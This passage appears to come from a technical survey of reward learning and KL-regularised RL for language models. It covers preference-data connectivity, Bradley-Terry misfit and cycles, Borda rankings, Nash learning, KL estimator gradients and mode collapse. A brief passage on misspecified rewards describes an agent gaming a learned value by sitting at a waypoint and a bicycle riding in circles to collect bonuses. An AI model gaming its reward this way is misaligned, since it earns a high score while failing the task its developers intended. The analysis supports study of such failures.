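where f and g are any two different rewards that the model can represent and Δf is the gap that f assigns to a training pair. The variance is taken over test responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. For a table, λ corresponds to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is, the Fiedler value, which is zero if the graph falls into separate parts. For a weighted sum of features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

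If the true reward is among those the model can represent, and all of these are bounded, then for any k > 0, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ P( |margin| ≥ k ) − D × C / ( k²λ ).

Here D is a constant, and C depends on the model's flexibility and falls as the dataset grows. A developer can't use the bound to work out how many labels to collect, because D and the true margins are unknown. But they can calculate λ for an actual dataset.

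Pukdee and colleagues tested this on four preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs, using embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They tested all four reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with new labels from a strong existing reward model, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
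|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but much higher connectivity than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus more on safety, and it beat both. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins, and did best. This fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to rule out the simpler explanation that training works better on data similar to the test. PKU-SafeRLHF also had a similar accuracy to HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The margins in the table come from the fitted rewards, while the theorem is about the true rewards, and fitted margins can depend on how long training lasts.

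In synthetic experiments, where the true reward was known, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high. We would expect this from a worst-case measure. A low λ means the data cannot distinguish some pair of rewards, but the true reward may not be one of them. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

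*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* shows that a larger N increases the margins, because the chosen response is closer to the top, but reduces connectivity, because fewer comparisons involve responses of middling quality. The paper recommends a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating responses is the main cost.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Comparisons between answers to different prompts would remove most of the free constants. If these comparisons linked all the prompts, only one constant would remain for the whole dataset, as in Theorem 3.9.

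Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for a different reason. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the distribution of rewards, two answers to different prompts differ more in reward on average than two answers to the same prompt. Labellers should make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. In one example with Gaussian rewards, doubling the spread raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%.

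But labels that are almost always correct can still provide very little information about which answer to a prompt is better. Suppose the rewards for one prompt are about 5 points higher than those for another. An answer to the first prompt will beat an answer to the second about 99.3% of the time, and another answer to the first prompt that is 0.5 better will win 99.6% of the time.

In experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs nevertheless picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. Sun and colleagues used three open models and a fine-tuned version of each, trained reward models on 40,000 labelled pairs per run, and used them to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. The advantage of cross-prompt pairs was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality. It mostly disappeared when each same-prompt pair consisted of the best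 and the worst of ten responses.

An existing reward model supplied all the labels and scored the results. If that model was trained on same-prompt comparisons, its scores would contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and the cross-prompt labels would partly reflect those constants. The experiments do not test whether people can consistently make the harder comparisons this method would require of them, such as whether a translation of "merci" is better than an answer to a physics question.

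## What does a reward model learn when people do not choose as the model says?

Even unlimited comparisons determine the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, only if people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and often they don't. Groups of people disagree in ways that no single score can express, and a labeller may judge a reply by where they expect the conversation to go. Training still gives every response a score in these cases, but the score no longer has its intended meaning.

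### When some reward fits the choices

Suppose A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A must then beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition. Let P(x, y, y′) be the share of the data in which y beats y′ on prompt x. Some reward fits the choice probabilities if and only if there is a positive function h with

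P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that people compared. The reward is then log h. Equivalently, the odds must multiply to 1 around every closed loop of comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry model places strict conditions on people's choices. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that the model implies strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. Choices can satisfy this property and still not fit the model. If all three rates are 60%, for example, the property holds, but the model requires A to beat C 69% of the time.

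Preference data typically has only one pair of responses per prompt, which forms no loop and so cannot violate the condition. A table of rewards could fit any such data, as long as the choice probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. The misfit appears only when a network shares parameters across many prompts.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the condition holds whenever the winning and losing responses are independent draws, for example from a good and a bad generator. They treat strong dependence, as when someone edits a bad response to produce the good one, as a warning sign, but it is weak evidence. The winner and loser are dependent even when people compare two random responses and choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, because a mediocre response wins mostly against bad ones. Multiplying the odds around loops is a more direct test, though it needs many labels for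 each pair.

### The fit depends on what people compared

When no reward fits, training finds a compromise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

average over compared pairs of KL( true choice probabilities ‖ fitted choice probabilities ),

where each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Minimising the loss therefore projects the true preferences onto the closest ones that the reward model can express. The theorem only rewrites the loss, so it holds for a network as well as for a table.

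The weights can decide which response wins. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time with probability 2/3. At the optimum, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which gives these scores:

| Comparisons of A–B, B–C, C–A | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 1,000, 8,000, 1,000 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
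| 1,000, 1,000, 8,000 | −0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

The preferences are the same in every row, but any of the three responses can score highest. In the second row, the scores get the A–B preference right and the other two wrong. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, the Gibbs policy produces the top-scoring response 94% of the time, even though the score differences look small. Multiplying all the counts by a thousand would not change these results.

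In a synthetic experiment, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no reward fitted them but the projection stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the projection in both cases. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. A developer with several labels per pair can at least choose the weights, such as by giving every pair the same total weight, which produces a three-way tie for the cycle above.

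### How common are cycles?

A cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, the majority preferences form the cycle above, called a Condorcet cycle.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the response the majority prefers gets the higher reward, which is a much weaker condition than a Bradley-Terry fit. It proves that, if there are no exact ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Without a cycle, some response beats all the others, so we can give it the highest reward, remove it and repeat. If there is a longer cycle, some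 three of its responses also form a cycle, so it is enough to check triples.

Their second result concerns a panel of at least three labellers, each of whom draws a ranking of n responses at random. Either all rankings are equally likely, or they follow the Luce model, in which a labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to a positive weight, then picks the next from the remaining responses in the same way. If the weights stay between fixed bounds, the panel's majority votes contain a cycle with probability at least

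1 − c₁ e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This approaches 1 as n grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

The assumptions support a narrower conclusion, that the cycles come from asking only a few people. Under the Luce model, a random labeller prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley-Terry model with reward log λ, so the preferences of the whole population contain no cycle. With a reward gap of 1, a majority of three labellers picks the worse response 18% of the time, while a majority of 101 almost never does.

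Under the theorem, a single cycle among thousands of responses also counts as a failure. Because the weights are bounded, rewards stay within the same range as the number of responses grows, so many responses end up with almost equal rewards, and a cycle among those does little harm. When there were only three responses, Liu and colleagues found cycles in about 6% of random mixtures of the six possible rankings.

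Real labellers don't draw their rankings independently from one distribution, and shared views can make cycles rarer or more persistent. The three equal groups above produce a cycle however many people vote. But the available data are limited evidence of how often cycles occur among responses to the same prompt. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examined triples of language models in which the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third. A Bradley-Terry ranking preserved this order in 77% of triples from Chatbot Arena and 57% from another dataset, though small numbers of votes may explain some of the failures. When language models judged long answers in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), the rate of cycles ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

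Developers often treat cycles as mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This makes sense for careless labels, but it also removes genuine disagreement.

### When the majority's favourite loses

Disagreement can change what the reward model learns even without a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is or which criterion they used. The paper proves that if every pair is equally common in the data and the reward function is unrestricted, the fitted reward model ranks responses by Borda count. It defines a response's Borda count as its average probability of beating the others.

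The reason is again that predicted and actual wins match at the optimum:

Σ_b σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ_b P(a beats b).

The left side is larger for responses with a higher reward, so the response with the most wins gets the highest score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank the options A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Fitted score |
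|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | 40% | 70% | 0.31 |
| B | 0% | – | 40% | 20% | −1.24 |
| C | 60% | 60% | – | 60% | 0 |

A majority prefers C to each alternative, but A gets the highest score. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the Gibbs policy produces A 21 times as often as C.

Choosing A is defensible, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank C last. The influence of B is harder to justify. Without B in the data, C would score 0.41 higher than A, so including B reverses their order even though nobody prefers B to A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related problem with clones, where adding similar options can change the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that labellers can gain by misreporting their preferences. Here, C's three supporters could make C win by falsely ranking A last.

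Preference data for language models rarely cover all pairs equally. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from one language model, the same derivation shows that the fitted reward ranks responses by their average probability of beating a sample from that model. New data from a changed policy can therefore change the ranking even if nobody's preferences have changed. The result is also only approximate for a network, because the Borda theorem requires unrestricted reward functions, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes.

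*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, that the fitted reward agrees with pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person's choice, which may differ from what most people prefer.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot that can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it wastes the time of 80% of users, lowering their utility by 1 point each, and raises the utility of the other 20% by 20 points each. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 3.2 points, but 80% of users prefer a reply without it, so the reward model scores the reply that mentions it 1.39 lower. The difference in scores would be the same if the information were worth a thousand points to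 the other 20%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons that depend on hidden context, such as a user's income. The fitted order is correct if the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every response, but that isn't the case here.

The same paper tests this on HH-RLHF, where some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time. Training on both kinds of label raised this to 25.1%. Using a model trained to predict a distribution of scores for each response, and ranking responses by a low quantile of that distribution, reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

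### When the score is a value

So far, people have judged only what is in front of them. In a long task, they may also consider what will happen next. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume that people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best available one. Fitting the usual model then recovers the optimal advantage instead of the reward. When each action has a definite outcome and γ = 1, this is

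A*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where V* is the value under the best policy. It is the original reward with potential-based shaping, so the best policies stay the same.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) assume that people judge a segment by the reward collected so far plus the value of the state where it ends, while the learned reward depends only on the state. If people compare single steps from the same starting state, and these comparisons link all states, the learned reward equals the value function V* plus a constant. It lacks the term −V*(s), which would cancel the bonus for reaching a promising state when an agent leaves and returns, so the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly, as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

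In their example, the starting state has a reward of 0, a waypoint has a reward of −1, and a goal has a large reward, after which the agent returns to the start. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and an attempt to leave the start succeeds one time in 15. The best policy keeps going around this circuit and earns 1.12 per step on average. If we set the value of the start to 0, the waypoint has a value of 16.8 and the goal 18.9. An agent that treats these values as rewards gets 16.8 per step by staying at the waypoint, but only 2.1 by going around the circuit. So it stays at the waypoint and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to reach.

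When the model gives a single response to a prompt, the distinction disappears because nothing follows the response. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most language model training works this way. The distinction matters in longer conversations. Suppose labellers score a clarifying question 0.9 because a good answer, which scores 1, usually follows. If training adds up the scores over five turns, five questions total 4.5, while one question followed by the answer totals 1.9. If training instead treats each reply as a separate choice, the model answers as soon as the answer scores higher than another question. Knox and colleagues observe that developers trained early chatbots in this second way, which is correct if the scores are advantages.

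Scores that include future value can therefore be harmless, as long as training uses them to compare actions in the same state and the future stays as labellers expected. A step such as "run the tests" may score highly because the tests usually catch errors. If the tests are no longer available, that score is too high, even though the true reward, working code, hasn't changed. Changing the policy can cause the same problem. Labellers may value a clever first step because they expect an expert to finish the solution, but the model being trained can't finish it.

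Even with a fixed environment, a fitted advantage contains errors. Adding a constant to every step leaves the predicted choices between segments of equal length unchanged, but it can make an agent end a task too early or never. Knox and colleagues compared using the fitted advantage as a reward with taking the action with the highest advantage, and performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. Including steps after the end of a task in the segments being compared reduced the error.

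Developers can also try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to follow a particular preference model, which brought their choices closer to it. The effect did not carry over to a new task, possibly because of fatigue. Rewording the question worked less consistently than training.

### Optimising preferences without a reward

A general preference model takes both responses as input and predicts the probability that one beats the other. It can represent cycles, but it doesn't identify a best response. Nash learning from human feedback, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes, therefore looks for a policy that does well against every rival:

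maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Since both sides have the same options, the solution π* satisfies P(π* beats π′) ≥ 1/2 for any rival π′. For the cycle with probabilities of 2/3, π* produces each response a third of the time. For the five labellers, it always produces C. Neither solution depends on how often people compared each pair, provided that the preference model is accurate.

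Adding KL penalties for both sides makes the equilibrium unique but weakens the guarantee to

P(π* beats π′) ≥ 1/2 + β( KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) ).

A rival that departs further from the reference policy can therefore win more than half the time.

Liu and colleagues argue that this approach protects minority preferences because the solution mixes several responses whenever no response beats all the others. But when one response does beat all the others, the unpenalised solution produces only that response, and the output doesn't reflect the preferences of the two labellers who rank C last. The grant information would still be missing too, because the method uses only the number of people who prefer each response.

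The guarantee describes the equilibrium, which training may not reach. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that one algorithm converges exponentially fast after an initial phase if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. That condition is implausible for text, because Liu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium gives zero probability to any response that loses to all the others, as some string of gibberish presumably does. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) bounds the amount of data needed, but assumes a finite set of policies.

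*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites some evidence that the approach works in practice. In a summarisation experiment, a Nash-trained model won 59.8% of comparisons with a model trained on a reward. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes a method that does not train the policy. The method samples N responses, predicts the outcome of every pairing and computes the equilibrium by linear programming. For 16 responses, this takes 120 pairwise predictions instead of 16 reward scores. The guarantee covers only rivals that choose among the same 16 responses.

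## Does training reach the optimum that the KL formula describes?

Given a reward, whether from labels or from an automatic checker, the Gibbs formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty. The formula is exact for language models as well as for tabular policies, but whether training gets close to this best policy depends heavily on β.

### Deriving the formula

Fix a prompt and write the Gibbs policy as

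π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective gives

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero if π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treats training with a KL penalty as matching a target distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* proposed a related interpretation in 2022, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence.

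Suppose the reference policy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and a right answer with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of the right answer by exp(2), about 7.39. The weights are then 0.9 for the wrong answer and 0.739 for the right one, which normalize to probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. At β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), about 22,026, and the right answer's probability is 0.9996.

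With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal success rate depends only on β and on the reference policy's success rate q. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as σ( log(q/(1 − q)) + 1/β ). It is always below 1, so any penalty leaves some probability on wrong answers. Dymetman solves the same equation for β. For a 90% success rate, β must be 0.23 if q is 0.1 and 0.45 if q is 0.5. This works for one prompt, but the prompts in a training set vary widely in difficulty. At β = 0.23, the optimal success rate on a prompt with q = 0.001 is only about 7%.

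### What the formula needs

The derivation requires that:

- the policy can be any distribution over responses;
- the reward is exact;
- the averages are exact;
- the reference policy gives the response some probability;
- the optimisation runs all the way to the optimum.

Training can fail to reach the optimum simply because it draws a finite number of samples. Suppose β = 0.04 and the reference policy solves a prompt once in a million attempts. Under the formula, the best policy solves it more than 99.99% of the time. But a run that samples eight responses at a time needs 125,000 groups, on average, to produce one success. Until then, every response to this prompt earns the same reward. The model may still improve on it by learning from other prompts, but the formula does not describe that process.

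The condition on the reference policy carries over to language models because it doesn't depend on how the policy represents its probabilities. If π_ref(y) = 0 and π(y) > 0, the log-ratio is infinite and the objective is minus infinity, whatever the reward. A response that the reference policy never produces therefore stays at zero probability under any finite penalty.

A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so strictly speaking no response starts at zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum then gives every action a positive probability as well. A more informative statement for rewards between 0 and 1 is the bound

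π*(y) ≤ π_ref(y) exp(1/β).

At β = 0.04, the factor is about 7 × 10^10, so a response with a reference probability of 10^−30 can't rise above 10^−19. At β = 0.001, the factor is about 10^434, so the bound is vacuous for most responses of a few hundred tokens.

### When the network cannot represent the optimum

The identity in the derivation holds for every policy, so if training can reach only some policies, the best of them is the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π*). The reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it heavily penalises giving responses that the target almost never gives. It penalises leaving out some of the target's good responses much less. The forward KL divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), averages over the target's responses and penalises omissions heavily.

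The crude translation policy from the first section, which ignores its first token when it picks the second, illustrates the effect. Suppose "thank you" and "many thanks" now both earn 1, the other two answers earn 0, and the reference policy gives all four the same probability. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy splits almost all its probability equally between the two good answers. The crude policy can't do this, because if it uses both first tokens and both second tokens, it also produces "thank thanks" and "many you". Its best option is to write just one of the good answers more than 99.9% of the time. At β = 0.6, the Gibbs policy gives a good answer 84% of the time, but the best crude policy is the reference policy itself, which gives a good answer only half the time.

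Dymetman trained a similar policy with exact gradients. Each response consists of three tokens, each of them 0, 1 or 2, and is valid if the first and last tokens match. The policy's only input is the previous token. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal target for small β is the filtered model (the reference policy restricted to valid responses), which spreads its probability over all nine valid responses.

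Dymetman criticises the KL-regularised objective because policies with better coverage exist in the same class. But the policy with the smallest forward KL from the filtered model produces valid output only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference policy's 35%, and few developers would accept so low a rate in exchange for better coverage.

A transformer conditions on the whole prefix, so it does not have this limitation, though it may have others. Dymetman cites a 2021 result by Lin and colleagues about autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time. Applying a simple filter to such a model can produce a distribution that no autoregressive model can match.

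Matching the Gibbs policy can be harder than filtering finished text, because the model must choose its first token according to which continuations will pass the filter. Suppose the prompt is the product of two 300-digit primes, writing either prime earns a reward of 1, and the reference policy writes 300 random digits. The reference policy produces each prime with probability 10^−300, but at β = 0.001 the Gibbs policy writes one of them almost every time. To match it, a network would have to factor the product before writing the first digit.

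The function that estimates the reward can also be too limited. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound the cost of this. Their learner answers one prompt per round and observes a noisy reward. It then refits its reward estimate, adds a bonus for uncertainty and samples from the resulting Gibbs policy. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward function in the learner's class. After T rounds, the total shortfall from the true optimum is, with high probability, at most a constant times

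(1/β) × [ d log(NT/δ) + Tζ² ].

Here N is the number of functions in the class, d measures how hard they are to tell apart, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If d grows slowly with T, the first term becomes negligible per round. The second term adds ζ²/β every round, however long training lasts.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy falls short of the optimum by at most 1. The bound is therefore vacuous once ζ reaches √β, even if its constant is 1. This threshold is 0.2 at β = 0.04 and 0.03 at β = 0.001. A real reward model's ζ could easily exceed it, since ζ is the worst error on any string, including gibberish. The version for H successive steps replaces Tζ² with H³Tζ². For 500 tokens and β = 0.04, with a reward of up to 1 per token, that version becomes vacuous at ζ = 0.0004.

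The learner must also know ζ in advance or search over possible values. The theorem assumes the learner can sample exactly from any Gibbs policy, so it doesn't cover a network that cannot represent the optimum.

### A good estimate can have the wrong gradient

No program can sum over all possible responses, so training software estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. With δ = log(π_θ/π_ref) for a sampled token, the common estimators are

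k1 = δ, k2 = δ²/2, k3 = e^(−δ) − 1 + δ.

Both k1 and k3 equal the KL divergence on average, and k3 usually varies less. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, as in InstructGPT, or add it to the loss, as in GRPO. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number that raises or lowers the reward for a sampled response, whereas in the loss, the software differentiates it directly.

Changing the parameters θ affects the average penalty in two ways. It changes the estimate for each response, and it changes how often the model writes that response. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the correct gradient is the sum of both effects. Putting the estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, and putting it in the reward captures only the second. For k1, the first effect averages to zero because probabilities add up to 1. So k1 gives the correct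 gradient on average when it is in the reward, but adds only noise when it is in the loss.

In the earlier example, the reference probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If training has reached 0.5 and 0.5, the true divergence is 0.51, and its gradient with respect to the right answer's softmax score is 0.55.

| Estimator | Average value | Gradient if in the reward | Gradient if in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
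| k1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| k3 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Differentiating the estimator k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient of the KL divergence, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence itself. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves this for samples from the current policy and combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. For a sequence, the result holds only if the log-ratio of the whole response is squared. Applying k2 token by token ignores how an early token affects the divergence at later tokens. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, had already warned about such partial gradients and about differentiating a KL estimate in the loss. None of these simple versions is exact when the samples come from an older policy.

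GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence at each token. This changes the optimum, apart from any effect of how GRPO normalises its rewards. In the two-answer example, the optimal probability of the right answer under a forward penalty is 59% at β = 0.5 and 91% at β = 0.1. The Gibbs formula gives 45% and 99.96%. The support guarantee also no longer holds, because the optimum under a forward penalty can give probability to high-reward responses that the reference policy never produces (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*).

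Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics to compare two KL estimators, k1 and k3, each placed in either the reward or the loss. Training was often unstable with k1 in the loss, and it partly or completely collapsed with k3 in the reward. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. With Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

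The collapses are good evidence that a wrong gradient can harm training. The two stable versions are harder to compare, because the same β doesn't make their penalties equally strong. In the example above, the forward penalty keeps the success rate much lower at β = 0.1, so part of k1's advantage may come from a weaker pull towards the reference policy.

### How developers set β

Recent values of β span three orders of magnitude. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common. Shah and colleagues used values from 0.05 to 1 when training on fresh samples, and 0.005 when the samples came from policies several updates old. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested 0.04, which it attributes to the fine-tuning library TRL, as an example of a strong penalty. This penalty delayed the collapse of training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method. Shah and colleagues also found that lower values gave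 higher accuracy, although with old samples a small penalty stabilised runs that were unstable without one.

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If training reached the optimum each time, n rounds would give a policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(n r(y)/β), where π_ref is the original reference. The effective penalty would then be β/n, so we can't determine from the reported β alone how far the final policy may move.

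The formula does not apply to the many runs that drop the KL penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, every policy that is always right is then optimal, whether it gives one answer or thousands. Dymetman proves that the Gibbs policy approaches the filtered model as β shrinks to zero, but at exactly zero the filtered model is only one of these optima. A small positive β gives it only a slight advantage. For example, if a policy always gives the same right answer, and that answer makes up 1% of the filtered model's output, its objective at β = 0.001 is only 0.005 lower than the filtered model's, which sampling noise can easily hide.

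Developers also use the penalty to prevent forgetting. With a tabular policy, training on chat prompts could not change the answers to mathematics problems, so the formula does not cover forgetting. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat. It scored their mathematics performance on a scale where 100 is the level before chat training and 0 is the level after chat training without a penalty.

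| Model size | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 68 | 71 |
| 1.7 billion | 26 | 73 |
| 4 billion | −340 | 45 |

The negative score means that the largest model forgot more with the reverse penalty than without one. The size of the score overstates the extra forgetting, since the two ends of the scale must be close together for that model.

### Is the loss of diversity part of the optimum?

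Fine-tuned models often give less varied answers than the models they started from. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is a property of the optimum, so perfect optimisation would not cure it. Their argument rests on the ratio between two responses under the Gibbs policy:

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

If the reference policy gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes about 10^43 times as likely at β = 0.001. If a reward model scores one of two good poems slightly higher, the optimal policy will therefore almost never produce the other. A probability of 10^−43 does not prevent collapse in practice, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the optimum cannot collapse because every action has positive probability. The argument of GX-Chen and colleagues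 is convincing for unequal rewards and a small β.

It is weaker when rewards are equal, which is normal with automatic checkers. The last term is then zero, so the two responses keep their original ratio at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. The reference policy often doesn't meet that definition either. At the optimum, rare correct answers stay rare, but they don't become rarer relative to the common ones.

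Dymetman cites studies in which a trained model solves fewer problems than the original when both get many attempts at each. The optimum cannot cause this decline on training prompts that the reference policy sometimes solves, because the Gibbs policy has a higher success rate on each of them and therefore a higher chance of at least one success in any number of attempts. On those prompts, the decline must come from limits on what the network can represent or from how training proceeded. The formula does not cover new prompts.

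An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also fits the optimisation explanation better than their own. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up with a single answer, usually 1, which the original model was more likely to write. The optimum would have kept the original ratio between the probabilities of the two numbers, but the runs that settled on 2 shifted probability towards the number that was originally less likely.

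Even in a table, exact gradients can favour the more common of two equally rewarded answers. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer has 0.6. Without a penalty, each softmax score changes in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. Both right answers have an advantage of 0.6, so their scores rise in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the gap between them widens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also analyses idealised learning dynamics and attributes this effect to the expected-reward objective. A KL penalty opposes the effect, but developers have to tune it carefully.

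Dymetman's experiment most clearly separates the two explanations. With access to the whole prefix, the three-token policy could represent the filtered model, but training at small β still collapsed. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The objective was the same, so the difference came from the optimization path. This is a toy experiment, but it suggests lowering β in stages.

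In larger runs, *ARMOR* (2026) found that raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL from the reference policy, while the forward KL stayed high and fell much more slowly. *ARMOR* attributes the high forward KL to lost reasoning paths, but removing wrong answers also raises it. With q = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy has a reverse KL of 0.69 and a forward KL of 4.31. Doubling β lowers these to 0.65 and 1.81, so the forward KL falls much faster. The opposite pattern in *ARMOR* suggests that its runs were not following the optimum.

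If the aim is variety, developers can change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues pick the good response z in each batch that the reference policy finds most likely. They then set the reward of every good response y to

r(z) + β log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) ).

This makes all good responses equally likely at the optimum. In the number task, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The method also gives rare answers a larger reward during training, so we can't tell from its success whether the old optimum or the path training took caused the original problem. If applied to all text, the new target would give the same probability to every string the checker accepts, including right answers surrounded by irrelevant words. In practice, the model rarely samples such strings, so incomplete optimisation helps keep the output readable.

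## Is direct preference optimisation still equivalent to reward learning followed by optimisation?

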